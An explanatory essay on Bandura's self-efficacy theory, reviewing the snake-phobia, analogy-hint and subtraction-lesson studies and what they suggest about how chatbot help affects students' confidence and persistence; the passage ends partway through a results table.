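# Self-efficacy theory and the effect of AI help on learners' confidence and persistence

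## What self-efficacy is and what the theory predicts about help

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task, such as solving a quadratic equation or getting through a party without a cigarette. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the idea in *Self-efficacy* (1977) to explain why quite different treatments for phobias could all work. He proposed that every successful treatment changes what patients believe they can do, and that this belief influences whether they attempt the thing they fear, how much effort they put in, and how long they keep going when it turns unpleasant. Within a few years, psychologists had applied the idea to schools, sport, smoking and career choice.

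Bandura limited the claim from the start. Belief cannot make up for a missing skill, and people often don't do things they are sure they could do, because they have no reason to. He held that when people have both the skill and an incentive, self-efficacy is a major influence on what they choose to do and on their persistence, meaning how long they keep working at a hard task.

Self-efficacy theory predates AI chatbots by more than four decades, but it is relevant to them because it grew out of treatments in which therapists helped patients face their fears. Therapists demonstrated the feared activity, did it alongside the patient and broke it into small steps. Bandura therefore had to work out what people conclude about themselves when they succeed with help. The same question arises when a student pastes a problem into a chatbot and gets a finished solution seconds later.

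### Neighbouring beliefs

An outcome expectation is the belief that an action will lead to a certain result. Bandura distinguished it from self-efficacy because a person can have either without the other. Someone may be certain that revising every evening produces good grades but equally certain that she will never manage it, so her belief about grades does not lead her to revise. Schunk and Pajares, in *The Development of Academic Self-Efficacy*, describe the reverse case, a student who believes she can learn mathematics but expects a poor grade because the instructor dislikes her.

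Students may give up because they doubt their ability or because their effort goes unrewarded. Those who doubt their ability need skills and evidence that they have them, while those whose effort goes unrewarded need a different environment. AI could plausibly contribute to either kind of discouragement. One student might stop writing essays because she has come to doubt that she can write, while another who writes well might stop because she sees no point in spending four hours on what a machine produces in a minute. Researchers who record only who stopped cannot tell these two cases apart.

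Self-concept is a person's overall picture of themselves, and Schunk and Pajares point out that it includes both feelings of self-worth and judgements of capability. Maddux and Kleiman, in *Self-Efficacy*, describe self-esteem as solely a matter of self-worth, or how much people like themselves. A pupil can have high self-esteem and still know that she cannot do long division.

People use "confidence" for several different beliefs. The overview *Self Efficacy* (2022) quotes Bandura's objection that the word conveys how strong a belief is but doesn't specify what the belief is about. A student who has just copied a chatbot's solution to an integral may be very sure the answer is right, and may well be correct, yet have no idea whether she could solve the next integral on her own. Only her judgment about the next integral concerns self-efficacy, because it is about something she has yet to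 do.

Trust in an AI tool is a belief about the machine, so *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with a language model, treats it as separate from writers' self-efficacy. Belief in one's own skill at using AI is a hybrid of the two. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), an evaluation of generative AI in vocational education, cites research on this belief under the name "GAI self-efficacy". It is self-efficacy in Bandura's sense, since it is a belief about carrying out a task. But the task is getting good work out of a chatbot, and a student may be excellent at that and unable to do the work without it.

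### Level, strength and generality

Bandura described self-efficacy along three dimensions. Level, which he called magnitude in 1977, is how difficult a task people believe they can do. One pupil may believe she can add fractions but not divide them, while another believes she can do both. Strength is how sure people are that they can do each task. A weak belief collapses after a setback or two, so if two pupils both say they can add fractions, one may lose confidence at the first wrong answer while the other keeps it. Generality is how far the belief extends beyond the task and setting in which the person acquired it.

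Bandura distrusted broad questions about self-efficacy because a single score hides differences between situations. He noted that a person's self-efficacy for public speaking varies with the subject, the format and the audience. Maddux and Kleiman report that in most studies task-specific scales predict behaviour better than general ones, which have items such as "I can usually handle whatever comes my way."

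He also objected that researchers had been asking patients, usually once, how much they expected to benefit from a therapy. Patients tended to assume that the therapy would produce the change, so their answers mixed hope, wishful thinking and faith in the therapist with their beliefs about themselves. He was not surprised that such answers had little relation to how much people changed. Similarly, a survey that asks students how confident they feel about their coursework, without saying whether they can use a chatbot, may mix their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the chatbot.

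### Where the belief comes from

People form these beliefs, on Bandura's account, from four sources of information. There are their own successes and failures at the task, which he called performance accomplishments and which now usually go by the name of mastery experience. They watch other people try. They listen to others who tell them that they can do it, or that they can't. And they notice their own bodies, since a pounding heart before an exam looks like a sign of not being up to it. (Maddux and Kleiman add a fifth, imagining oneself succeed.)

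Bandura ranked mastery first, mainly because it is direct evidence. A learner who watches a classmate succeed has to infer that they are alike and that perhaps she can succeed too. Encouragement isn't based on the learner's own experience, so one bad attempt can undo it, and people do not necessarily believe it when their own history contradicts it. In *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, Bandura (1982) considered past accomplishments a far better guide than bodily signs, which he called "the indefinite stirrings of the viscera." Doing a task also builds skill at it, and having that skill is a good reason for confidence. He could also cite evidence that treatments in which phobic patients faced what they feared worked better than those in which they only imagined it or watched somebody else.

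Mastery experience includes failure. Repeated failures lower self-efficacy, especially when they come early. An occasional failure does little harm after a run of successes, and overcoming a failure through effort can make a person more persistent because she learns that she can get past hard obstacles. People who quit early keep their low opinion of themselves because they never get evidence against it. This suggests that instant answers can harm learners regardless of how they feel about the machine. A student who asks for the solution at the first sign of difficulty avoids a failure, but she doesn't learn that she could have solved the problem with another ten minutes of work.

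### How a learner reads a success

In his 1982 paper, Bandura argued that people's self-efficacy depends more on how they interpret their successes than on the successes themselves. Some of the patients he treated gained a lot of self-efficacy from an early success, then mastered several harder tasks with no further change.

People interpret their successes and failures largely through attribution, the causes they give for them. Bandura expected a success to raise self-efficacy more when people credit it to skill than when they credit it to luck or "special external aids", and he thought they were more likely to credit the aids when the aids were more extensive. He expected a failure to lower self-efficacy more when people blame their ability than when they blame unusual circumstances. He added that people may also discount a success achieved with safeguards, acting boldly wherever they see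 safeguards but keeping all their old doubts about what would happen without them.

Learners also judge their ability by how much effort a success took. Succeeding with little effort suggests high ability, while succeeding only after long work suggests less. Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, found a modest sign of this among children teaching themselves subtraction. Those who finished each lesson faster judged themselves more capable (a correlation of .32). But learners find out a lot about their ability from success at a challenging task and nothing new from success at an easy one.

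These rules conflict when answers arrive instantly. Suppose a student finishes a problem set in ten minutes with a chatbot. She can conclude that she is good at this, that the problems were easy, or that the chatbot did them. Only the first conclusion raises her self-efficacy, and finishing quickly doesn't determine which one she will draw.

Bandura recommended giving people as much help as they need at first, then withdrawing it and letting them perform alone. He disagreed with some psychologists who took the attribution argument to mean that people must work without help to believe in themselves. On his view, heavy help does not harm self-efficacy as long as the person eventually performs alone.

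### Two opposed predictions

The rule about external aids predicts that students will discount successes they achieve with a chatbot. A student who asks for a solution and gets a correct one credits the chatbot. She has learned nothing about her own capability, so her self-efficacy stays the same. It may even fall if she takes her request as a sign that she needed help. She has also skipped the practice that would have given her better evidence of her capability.

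Decades before chatbots, Bandura described how self-doubt and reliance on help can reinforce each other. He used the term proxy control for getting a result by having someone else act for you. People often welcome it because doing things oneself is laborious and risky, but he thought one drawback was that it restricts their own efficacy. People who doubt themselves rely on the proxy, and so lose chances to build the skill that would have eased the doubt.

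Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, apply this to the emails students write to their instructors. Twelve students at North American universities mapped whom they write to. They used AI in 62 of the 80 groupings of recipient and channel that involved teaching or administrative staff, but in only 6 of the 30 that involved peers. Doubt about their own writing underlay the several reasons they gave. In the model Ren and Cho build from these interviews, a friendly reply adds a little to a student's confidence in her own writing if she wrote the email herself, but adds to her confidence in using the chatbot if the chatbot wrote it. They acknowledge that their data support the link from low confidence to delegation, but not the reverse. They infer that delegation lowers confidence further, and they did not follow students over time. They did not test unaided writing either, but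 they predict that heavy delegators would still recognise a good professional email while becoming less able to write one.

If the student credits herself, the theory predicts that her confidence will be inflated. She chose the question, picked between two drafts, changed a few words and handed the essay in under her own name. She also finished quickly, which can look like a sign of ability. Before AI, her reasoning would have been sound. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains that when people work without tools, the quality of what they produce closely tracks their competence. With AI, a novice can hand in work that looks like an expert's, because part of the competence sits in the system. Anyone who still judges her ability by the quality of her output will therefore overestimate it.

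People can misremember whether they or an AI produced a piece of work, particularly when both contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and elaborated them, with or without AI at each step, and then had to recall the source of each. For the elaborations, using AI only for the idea cut the odds of a correct answer by 65 percent compared with working without AI throughout, and using it only for the elaboration cut them by 63 percent. Participants also overrated their own accuracy. People may therefore take credit for text an AI wrote, but the finding doesn't show that this is the usual mistake, since they could also credit the AI with their own work. The finding is also about memory, and has no bearing on self-efficacy until someone measures that too.

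The theory predicts that a student who discounts her successes will give up early once the chatbot is gone, while a student with an inflated belief in her ability will start boldly but may prepare badly. Bandura thought strong self-efficacy helps people apply a skill they already have but is a mixed blessing while they are still learning, because those who feel supremely capable see little need to study. He cited the educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon, who found that children who felt sure of themselves as learners put less effort into media they considered easy, and learned poorly from them. Chatbots look easier than most media, so the same could happen with them.

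Which prediction holds depends on whether learners credit their success to themselves or to the AI, and Bandura's remark about extensive aids is a rough guide to which they will do. Learners should discount their success more often when the AI gives a direct answer, because its role is then obvious. Inflated confidence is more likely when the learner's contribution is hard to separate from the AI's. Both could happen in the same classroom, in which case the class's average confidence might barely change.

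In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, a small pilot by Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), Korean undergraduates wrote argumentative essays with AI help for ideas, for sentences, for the whole process, or with none. Writing self-efficacy was high and rising among students who had help with ideas, but fell steadily among those who had help with sentences. With full support it was high but flat, and students showed signs of feeling less ownership of the text. Flat self-efficacy and weaker ownership are roughly what we would expect if students discount success achieved with help. The decline under sentence-level help is harder to explain; perhaps students were discouraged by seeing their own sentences beside better ones. Song and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and they report students' beliefs without testing their unaided writing.

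### What AI could do through the other sources

A chatbot can also serve as a model for learners to watch, since it demonstrates methods step by step. Bandura held that competent models teach strategies as well as inviting comparison. But a chatbot is a very poor model for learners to compare themselves with. Phobic patients benefited more from watching people who struggled and then succeeded than from watching adept performers, and observers may attribute an effortless demonstration to special expertise that they lack. Schunk and Pajares add that similarity to the model matters most for students who are unsure of themselves. Watching a classmate get stuck for a quarter of an hour and then solve a problem should raise such a student's self-efficacy more than watching a chatbot solve it without difficulty.

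Praise from a chatbot is verbal persuasion, and its effect depends on whether the listener finds the persuader credible, expert and trustworthy. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), a study in computing education, learners who believed their feedback came from a human instructor spent more time on the task and stayed more focused than learners who received equally prompt feedback labeled as AI. The effects were medium-sized and statistically significant only before correction for multiple tests. An exploratory analysis suggested that learners who did not believe the feedback came from a human did worse than those who knew it was AI. Time on task measures persistence, and self-efficacy may or may not have changed with it. Bandura warned that encouraging people without arranging for them to succeed leads to failures that discredit the persuader and lower self-efficacy further, which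 is a risk when a chatbot calls every draft excellent.

Having help available should also calm people, and people tend to expect success when they are not tense. But as with safeguards, a student may feel calm because the chatbot is open in the next window, and lose that calm when it closes.

Some software is also designed to provide mastery experience. Intelligent tutoring systems set a problem in steps and respond to each one, but leave the solving to the student. *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice* (2026) compares these systems with practice on paper, expecting that they could foster self-efficacy through perceived success and feedback. The theory gives that expectation some support, because a student who has worked through the steps can credit herself for the work. By the same reasoning, hints from a chatbot should support self-efficacy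 more than direct answers do.

### Measuring the belief and checking it

Bandura measures self-efficacy by showing people a set of tasks graded by difficulty and having them rate privately how sure they are that they can do each one, usually in steps of ten up to 100. Bandura and Schunk showed children pairs of subtraction problems for two seconds, long enough to see what kind of problems they were but much too short to start solving them. They calculated the strength of a child's self-efficacy as the sum of the ratings divided by the number of problems.

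Suppose a student rates her confidence on five problems as 90, 80, 60, 40 and 30. The strength of her self-efficacy is the average, 60. To compare belief with performance, the researcher picks a cut-off, here 50, and counts every rating at or above it as "I can do this". The student then takes a test with five problems of the same kinds and solves the first two.

| Problem | Rating | Judges herself able (cut-off 50) | Solves it | Judgement and result agree |
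|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 80 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 60 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 40 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 30 | no | no | yes |

She judged herself able to do three of the five problems, and her judgements matched her results on four of the five, or 80 percent. Calibration is how closely a person's judgement of their ability matches what they then do. Her one error was an overestimate, the more common kind among the children Bandura and Schunk tested.

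The agreement figure depends on the cut-off. At 40, the same student claims she can solve four problems and agreement drops to three in five. At 70, she claims two and is right about all five. Bandura and Schunk calculated agreement at several cut-offs and chose 40 as the best for their subtraction problems, but choosing a cut-off this way can make the match look better than it is. Bandura considered it more precise to drop the cut-off and calculate how often people succeed at each strength of belief. Researchers also often compare totals, which is cruder. This student's average rating is 60 and she solves 40 percent of the problems, so she is 20 points too optimistic. Totals can mislead, though, because someone may claim three problems and solve three, but not the same three.

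Belief, effort and learning need to be measured separately. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested three designs for AI help on 85 people, one of which gave guided hints, and found that effort, confidence and learning systematically diverged. Measures of confidence also need to specify the task and whether the learner has help. According to *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), researchers have found that frequent use of generative AI made university students feel more confident and efficient in academic tasks while making them more dependent on the technology. Both effects can occur together because a student may be right to feel confident about her coursework only while she has the chatbot.

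Bandura asked researchers to make sure people know what they will have to do, and under what circumstances, before they rate themselves. The student in the table might rate all five problems 90 if she assumes she may use a chatbot. That rating would be well calibrated for a test that allows one, but 50 points too high for a test that doesn't. So for every study of AI and learners' confidence, we need to know whether the learners were judging what they could do with the AI or without it, and whether the researchers tested them under the same conditions.

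## Help that is withdrawn and help that takes over

Bandura's main evidence that help can build people's confidence comes from an experiment he ran with Adams and Beyer and described in his 1977 paper *Self-efficacy*. The participants were adults whose fear of snakes disrupted their lives. Therapists gave some of them all the help they needed to handle a boa constrictor. The researchers then asked them what they could do alone and tested them without help.

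### Handling the boa

The people who handled the snake received a treatment Bandura called participant modeling. A therapist gave each person whatever aids they needed to complete a series of increasingly frightening tasks. Each person held the boa, put their open hands in front of its head as it moved around the room, held it in front of their face and let it crawl freely in their lap. They then had a short time to handle it by themselves. A comparison group only watched the therapist do the same things, for the same length of time. A control group received no treatment until the tests were over.

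All participants rated their self-efficacy on Bandura's usual kind of scale, with 18 tasks ranked from least to most threatening. They did this before treatment, after treatment, and again after a test of what they would actually do. The test used two snakes not used in treatment, another boa and a corn snake, which looks very different from a boa but is about as frightening.

Participant modeling raised self-efficacy most, watching raised it less, and the control group came last. Walsh (1986), in *The Effects of Performance Aids on Self-Efficacy During Analogical Reasoning*, later expressed the gap between the two treatments as an effect size, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. It was 1.0 for the number of tasks people thought they could do and 1.5 for how sure they were. Both are very large, but the comparison covered only 22 people.

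People's judgements also matched their behaviour closely. Their judgements about single tasks were right 89 percent of the time after participant modeling and 86 percent after watching. For tasks that people had not managed before treatment, those figures fell only to 82 and 79 percent. The more tasks people believed they could do, the more they did, with correlations of .83 after participant modeling and .84 after watching. The watchers had not touched a snake in treatment, so they cannot simply have predicted a repeat of what they had just done.

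Bandura also asked whether belief predicted behaviour better than past performance did. By the end of treatment, everyone who had received participant modeling had already done every task in the test with the treatment snake. Past performance therefore predicted that all of them would complete the test, but this was wrong for 28 percent of them with the new boa and 52 percent with the corn snake. Predicting that those who were fully sure of themselves would complete the test gave errors of 21 and 24 percent. The advantage was statistically significant for the corn snake and for both snakes together.

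It was easy for belief to predict better than past performance in this comparison, because everyone had the same record but their beliefs differed. They had also achieved that record largely with a therapist's help. The result is therefore stronger evidence that success with help is a poor guide to what someone will do in a new situation than that belief generally predicts better than past performance.

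In another study in the same paper, therapists helped people only with the group of tasks they had failed, and stopped once people could do those tasks. The researchers then tested them on harder tasks. People who had mastered the same tasks differed widely in how much they went on to do. Their self-efficacy correctly predicted whether they would manage a task 92 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time for frightening tasks they had never done before.

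### Strong aids, then none

The treatment followed the three stages that Bandura recommended. First, the therapist gives whatever help the patient needs to act. This can include demonstrating the task, joining in, breaking it into steps, keeping the first contacts short, providing protection, or starting with something less threatening. The therapist then withdraws this help as the patient improves. Finally, the patient practises alone, ideally in varied circumstances.

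Bandura defended strong aids against psychologists who wanted people to work unaided, or with help too subtle to notice. People with a severe phobia will not do what they dread if simply left to do it, so without strong aids they may have no success to interpret. He also thought that the doubts left by a heavily assisted success were easy to remove afterwards by having the patient succeed alone.

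He gave several reasons why practicing on one's own should work. It shows people that what they feared no longer upsets them, lets them improve their coping skills, and gives them successes they can't attribute to the therapist. It should also protect them from relapse. Someone who has handled many snakes alone and then gets a bad fright will learn to avoid the occasional dangerous snake, while someone who has hardly met a snake since treatment may go back to fearing them all.

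His 1982 article gives a reason not to rush this stage. Patients treated a weak new belief in their abilities as provisional and tested what they had learned before they became more confident. Some discovered something intimidating partway through a task, finished it successfully, and were less confident afterward than before. One unaided success may therefore not be enough to establish a learner's confidence.

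The snake experiment does not show how much each stage contributed, because everyone in the participant modeling group spent a short time alone with the boa before rating themselves, and no group received the aids without that time alone. Bandura based his claim that the full sequence works best on an earlier study with Jeffery and Gajdos. He also meant for help to be withdrawn gradually, after the patient could already do the task, whereas some recent experiments removed an AI assistant without warning.

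### When someone else does it

In the 1982 article, Bandura discussed proxy control, the kind of help that replaces a person's own action. People in laboratory studies preferred to have control themselves, but he pointed out that those studies mostly involved control that takes no skill or effort. Competence takes long hours of hard work, and people have to keep working at it because social and technological change alters what they need to know. Those who leave things to a proxy avoid that work, but their security then depends on the proxy's competence and goodwill.

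He cited experiments by Miller and her associates in which people could deal with a threat themselves or let somebody else do it. The researchers led some people to believe that they were good at coping, and these people handled the threat themselves. Those who believed they were less skilled readily handed it over. They were protected without the stress, while the people in charge did the work and worried about failing.

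These experiments are better evidence that self-doubt causes delegation than Ren and Cho's interviews with students about their emails, because the researchers manipulated what people believed. Neither the experiments nor the interviews show whether delegating then increases the doubt.

Ellen Langer's research on what she called illusory incompetence comes closer to that question. She studied situations that make people perform badly at things they can do well. Bandura's examples include merely having a very confident person nearby, concentrating on what is strange about a new task and overlooking the familiar parts, and having a subordinate role or a label that implies limited competence.

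Langer and Benevento tested the effect of such labels in 1978, in experiments on what they called self-induced dependence. People first did a task successfully on their own. They then worked in pairs on a different task, one as "boss" and the other as "assistant". When they returned to the original task alone, the assistants did worse than they had at the start, although they had not failed at anything in between and had no reason to have lost the skill.

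This finding concerns unaided performance. Bandura wrote that the mechanism "remains to be clarified" but suspected lowered self-efficacy. His evidence came from sport. When Weinberg and colleagues misled women into thinking they were physically stronger than they had believed, and men into thinking they were weaker, a large difference in strength between the sexes disappeared. In related experiments, the less people believed in their physical ability, the sooner they gave up in a competition. Those studies measured belief as well as performance, but they misled people about their ability rather than helping them.

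Langer later studied help itself in a 1982 trial with Avorn. According to the abstract, reproduced in the blog post *induced disability in nursing home* (2018), they randomly assigned 72 nursing home residents, with an average age of 78, to three groups. Over four sessions, staff gave one group extensive help with a simple jigsaw puzzle and gave another encouragement but hardly any help. The third group had no sessions. In a test afterwards, the residents given extensive help did worse than those given encouragement. Both groups had company and attention, so a lack of either probably doesn't explain the difference.

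It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. A student who tells a chatbot what to write is in some ways the boss, while one who pastes in her draft and accepts every correction is closer to the assistant. Langer's participants dealt with other people, and a subordinate role may matter less with a machine. The jigsaw trial is the nearest parallel because the helper did part of the task that the residents were supposed to be learning.

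### Hints on analogy problems

Walsh chose Bandura's claim about external aids as the subject of his doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, noting that psychologists had cited it since 1977 without testing it. The prediction seemed paradoxical to him because aids help people succeed, and success is supposed to raise self-efficacy.

He had 150 education students solve verbal analogies on a computer, such as "lawyer is to client as doctor is to what?" Four groups of 30 practised with hints that named the kind of relationship involved, such as part-whole. These groups differed in whether the hint came with the question or only after a mistake, and in whether it came automatically or when the student asked. A fifth group of 30 had no hints. All the students solved 60 practice problems, rated their confidence before each one, and saw an explanation of the right answer whenever they got one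 wrong. The final test had no hints.

Students credited the hints with just under 20 percent of their success. Even so, the groups with hints finished the practice as confident about the individual problems as the group without them. They also predicted higher scores on the final test, with 17.9 correct answers out of 23, against 16.5 for the group without hints.

Walsh found weak signs of the effect Bandura predicted. Students who credited more of their success to the hints were slightly less confident in the next round of practice, with correlations between -.16 and -.22. Among students who could choose when to see a hint, those who used more hints were also less confident in the next round, with a correlation of about -.3, but only in the first two of the three comparisons. Neither pattern lasted to the final test. The hints may not have caused the doubt, because students who were already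 unsure of themselves may have asked for more of them.

The thesis is reassuring about hints, but it is a weak test of Bandura's claim. The hints did not improve accuracy or speed, so students had little reason to credit them for their success. Walsh acknowledged that students may not have given the hints enough credit to affect their confidence. The hints named the type of analogy, which is far less help than the extensive aids Bandura had in mind, and no student received a finished answer before attempting the problem.

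Across all the groups in his data, confidence also rose more than skill. Confidence rose by almost a full standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary), while accuracy rose by a quarter of one, from 8.8 to 9.2 correct out of the 12 questions of the practised types. Students answered those questions in about half the time they had taken at the beginning. The final test repeated the questions from the first one, so students may have felt surer partly because they recognised the questions and answered them faster.

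### From phobias to schoolwork

Self-efficacy predicted performance much less well in Walsh's experiment than in Bandura's. Its average correlation with accuracy was .28, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the differences between students. Walsh calculated an average of about 36 percent for earlier studies, most of which used other kinds of task. This time, past performance was also a better predictor than self-efficacy. Students' scores on the first test correlated .73 with their final scores, while their confidence just before the final test correlated only .38. Repeating the questions must have strengthened the correlation between the two tests, but students also differed in their past scores, unlike the people with phobias in Bandura's experiment.

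Walsh suggested that the difference lies partly in the tasks. Someone who has to say whether she can hold a snake knows what she is being asked to do. A student glancing at an analogy may think she can solve it because she knows all the words, and only later find that the relationship between them is obscure. Most schoolwork is more like the analogy. A student's confidence about an essay or a proof depends on how well she understands what it requires, and beginners often don't understand the requirements well.

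He also suspected that the earlier studies had made belief look more powerful than it is. People who have just told an experimenter that they can do something may feel obliged to do it, and his students worked alone at a computer, where that pressure is lower. Bandura had answered this objection in 1982 by citing experiments in which people performed the same whether or not they had rated themselves first, and others in which public ratings matched behaviour no better than private ones, and sometimes worse. Walsh replied that such experiments often had only eight to ten people per group, too few to rule out a modest effect.

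Persistence is also harder to measure in schoolwork than in the treatment of phobias. Bandura counted how many tasks people completed before they stopped, and he suggested that later researchers measure how long people work at very hard or insoluble problems. Walsh included three analogies with no solution and found no reliable link between students' confidence and the time they spent on them, though he acknowledged that three items may be too few. On problems that did have solutions, more confident students spent less time. A student who spends a long time on an analogy may be stuck, whereas a phobic patient who stays near a snake is succeeding. Time on task is therefore a poor measure of persistence unless the problem is hard enough that a confident student would also need the time.

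A more basic difference is in skill. Bandura noted that everyone in the snake experiment could already make the necessary movements, such as picking something up, and had some incentive to overcome their fear. He expected belief to explain less where people differ in skill and motivation, as students in a classroom do. But he also thought that people who avoid what they fear fail to develop ways of coping with it, and that participant modeling taught them some, so the contrast isn't absolute.

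Bandura thought that a patient with a snake phobia who credits her progress to the therapist is mistaken. She held the snake herself, so her new competence is real, and practising alone corrects her view of it. By contrast, a student who credits a chatbot with the essay it wrote for her is right, and practising alone will not reveal a skill she never acquired.

The aids in the snake treatment also differed from a direct answer because the patient always performed the task, with her own hands on the snake even when the therapist handled it with her. A student who reads a finished solution is closer to the people who only watched. Those who saw the therapist succeed repeatedly improved their behaviour by 35 percent, compared with 10 percent for those who watched only briefly. But the people watching were learning that something they could already do was safe, whereas a student reading the solution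 to an integral has to learn how to solve it.

Walsh's experiment does not settle the matter either. He thought his students may already have been good at working out how pairs of words are related, and so may not have needed the hints. Neither experiment involved people learning a skill from scratch, which is when students most often turn to AI for answers.

Withdrawing help, the middle stage of Bandura's procedure, is risky for these learners in a way it was not for his patients. By the time the therapist withdrew the aids, the patients could do the task, and they usually discovered this when they tried it alone. A student who has relied on direct answers is likely to fail when she first works alone, and Bandura held that early failures do the most damage. A teacher using his procedure with AI would have to check that the student can do the work before withdrawing the help, and would do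 better to start with help that lets her solve the problems herself.

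## The subtraction lessons of 1981

Bandura and Schunk tested the theory on children who were learning a skill almost from scratch. The 40 children were seven to ten years old, with an average age of 8.4, and came from six elementary schools. Their teachers had identified them as far behind in arithmetic and uninterested in it. The study included only children who solved four or fewer of 25 subtraction problems. A third of them solved none, and another third solved one.

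Children who struggle with subtraction may not know how badly they are doing. In pilot work, the researchers had noticed that children who don't understand borrowing subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. For 42 minus 17, they write 35. They have no reason to think the rule is wrong, because it always produces an answer. So before the lessons began, the researchers had the children compare their first answers with the correct ones.

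### Booklets, goals and tests

The lessons came in seven sets. Each set began with a page that explained one operation, such as borrowing from a zero, with two worked examples. Six pages of problems followed. The children had seven half-hour sessions, on consecutive school days, to do the 258 problems. They worked at their own pace in the same room, facing away from each other. An experimenter read each explanation aloud. If a child asked for more help, the experimenter reread the relevant part and added nothing.

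Bandura and Schunk randomly assigned the children to four groups of ten. They suggested that one group aim for at least six pages a session (the near goal), and repeated the suggestion at the start of the second session. They suggested that another group aim to finish all 42 pages by the end of the seventh session (the distant goal). Both goals required 42 pages over seven sessions. They told a third group to do as many pages as possible, without mentioning goals. The last group took the tests but had no lessons beyond their ordinary schooling.

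People given a distant goal tend to turn it into a series of near ones by dividing it into daily portions. These children couldn't do that because they had not yet learned division.

The tests came the day after the fourth session, when each child in the lessons had received two hours of instruction. Children, who had practised using the self-efficacy scale by judging how far they could jump, saw examples of 25 types of problem for two seconds each and rated their self-efficacy for each type. They then took a test of 25 problems, 17 of them more complex than anything in the lessons, such as problems that required borrowing from three zeros in a row. The testers, who did not know which group a child was in, measured persistence by timing how long each child worked on a problem before solving it or giving up.

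### What changed

All three groups that had lessons became much better at subtraction. The children with near goals did best, and the other two groups did about equally well. The children without lessons solved 5 percent of the problems at the start and 8 percent at the end.

Self-efficacy followed a similar pattern. It rose most among the children with near goals, moderately among those with the distant goal and only slightly among those with no goals. It did not change among children who had no lessons. The children with near goals became even more confident after taking the final test, although nobody had told them how they had done. Those with the distant goal became slightly less confident.

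| Group | Lesson material completed | Minutes per lesson | Change in time spent on hard problems | Self-efficacy judgements that matched results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near goals | 74% | 21 | +90% | 80% |
| Distant goal | 55% | 29 | +22% | 54% |
| No goals | 53% | 30 | +39% | 51% |
| No lessons | – | – | −27% | 60% |

The children with near goals exceeded them. They completed 74 percent of the material in four sessions, or nearly eight pages a session. The other two groups averaged just under six, so they almost met the near goal without having been given it.

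This difference in pace complicates the results for skill. On average, the children with near goals had finished about five of the seven lessons, while the others had not quite finished four. The final test covered all seven operations, so the children with near goals may have done better partly because they had got further. Their confidence may also have grown because they knew more. Bandura and Schunk accepted that belief and skill probably raise each other during lessons, and they warned against inferring causes from their correlations. Among the 30 children who had lessons, self-efficacy correlated .40 with perfectly correct answers on the test, compared with .25 for performance in the lessons. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but with 30 children a gap of that size could easily be chance.

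The persistence results also need care. The 90 percent rise is large, but the three groups with lessons did not differ significantly from one another on the final test, only from the children without lessons. Time is also an ambiguous measure, as it was in Walsh's experiment, because a child who has learned to borrow twice needs time to do it, while a child who still subtracts the smaller digit from the larger finishes quickly and gets it wrong. The clearest evidence about persistence comes from the children without lessons, because they could not solve most of the problems however long they tried. Among them, the surer a child was, the longer she kept trying (a correlation of .63). The theory predicts this, but the group had only ten children.

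The day after the test, the researchers measured interest by leaving each child alone for 25 minutes with 60 subtraction problems and a simple task of matching symbols to digits. The children, who had been chosen partly because they disliked arithmetic, could do either or both. Nine in ten children with near goals did some subtraction, compared with about four in ten of the rest. The children with near goals also did just as much of the matching task as the others.

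The link between interest and self-efficacy was weaker than the theory might suggest, with a correlation of .27 across all 40 children. Interest was unrelated to how well the children had performed, and was most closely related to their scores on a standardised test of mathematical problem solving taken for their school district (.58). Bandura and Schunk suspected that interest grows some time after confidence does, and that a few days of lessons may have been too short to show it.

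### Evidence of progress

Bandura and Schunk argued that near goals worked because they let children see their progress. A child who has done six pages doesn't know whether that is good unless she has a standard to compare herself with. If she was aiming for six, she has succeeded, and she can succeed again the next day. If she was aiming for 42, she still has 36 pages to go and may feel that she has barely started. Near goals therefore give her a mastery experience every half-hour instead of only at the end of the course.

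The last column of the table gives the best support for this explanation. After two hours of practice, the children with the distant goal or no goals had become better at subtraction, but they judged their own ability no more accurately than children who had had no lessons. Only the children with near goals judged it accurately. Part of their accuracy, however, may have come from being both skilled and confident. A child who can solve most kinds of problem and believes she can solve most of them will usually be right, even if she can't tell which ones are hard for her.

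Later research, much of it his own, led Schunk to refine the advice on goals. In *Self-Efficacy and Academic Motivation* (1991), he recommended easy goals for beginners and harder ones as their skill grows, because a hard goal gives them more information about what they can do. He also reported a study of subtraction lessons for sixth-graders with learning disabilities. Those who set their own goals ended up with higher self-efficacy and more skill than those assigned goals.

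The children in 1981 achieved all this with no help except the explanation and two worked examples at the start of each lesson. A worked example is a finished solution, like a chatbot's direct answer, but these examples solved different problems from the ones the children then had to do. Every page a child completed was therefore her own work, so she could learn something about her own ability by counting pages. A teacher who sets near goals for students who use AI would need to count work that the AI cannot do for them, such as problems solved with the chatbot closed.

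Bandura and Schunk compared goals, not amounts of help. Every group with lessons had the same explanations and the same strict experimenter, so the experiment does not show that more help would have done harm. A tutor who gave hints might have taught these children more. We can conclude only that children a long way behind could learn from a page of explanation and a lot of practice, and that their confidence grew with what they learned.

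### "You've been working hard"

In *Effort Attribution*, Schunk (1981) used the same lessons to test whether it helps children to hear that their progress comes from effort. He recruited 40 children who lacked subtraction skills, with an average age of 9.1 years, and gave them three 40-minute sessions. In three of the four groups, an adult walked over to each child every eight minutes and asked, "What page are you working on?" After the child answered, the adult said "You've been working hard" to children in one group, "You need to work hard" to those in another, and nothing more to those in the third. The fourth group worked without these visits. As before, the adult only read the explanations aloud, and reread them if asked.

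| What the adult did | Problems solved (of 25), before and after | Self-efficacy (10 to 100), before and after | Seconds per hard problem, before and after | Pages completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You've been working hard" | 1.9, 17.3 | 44, 82 | 22, 31 | 81% |
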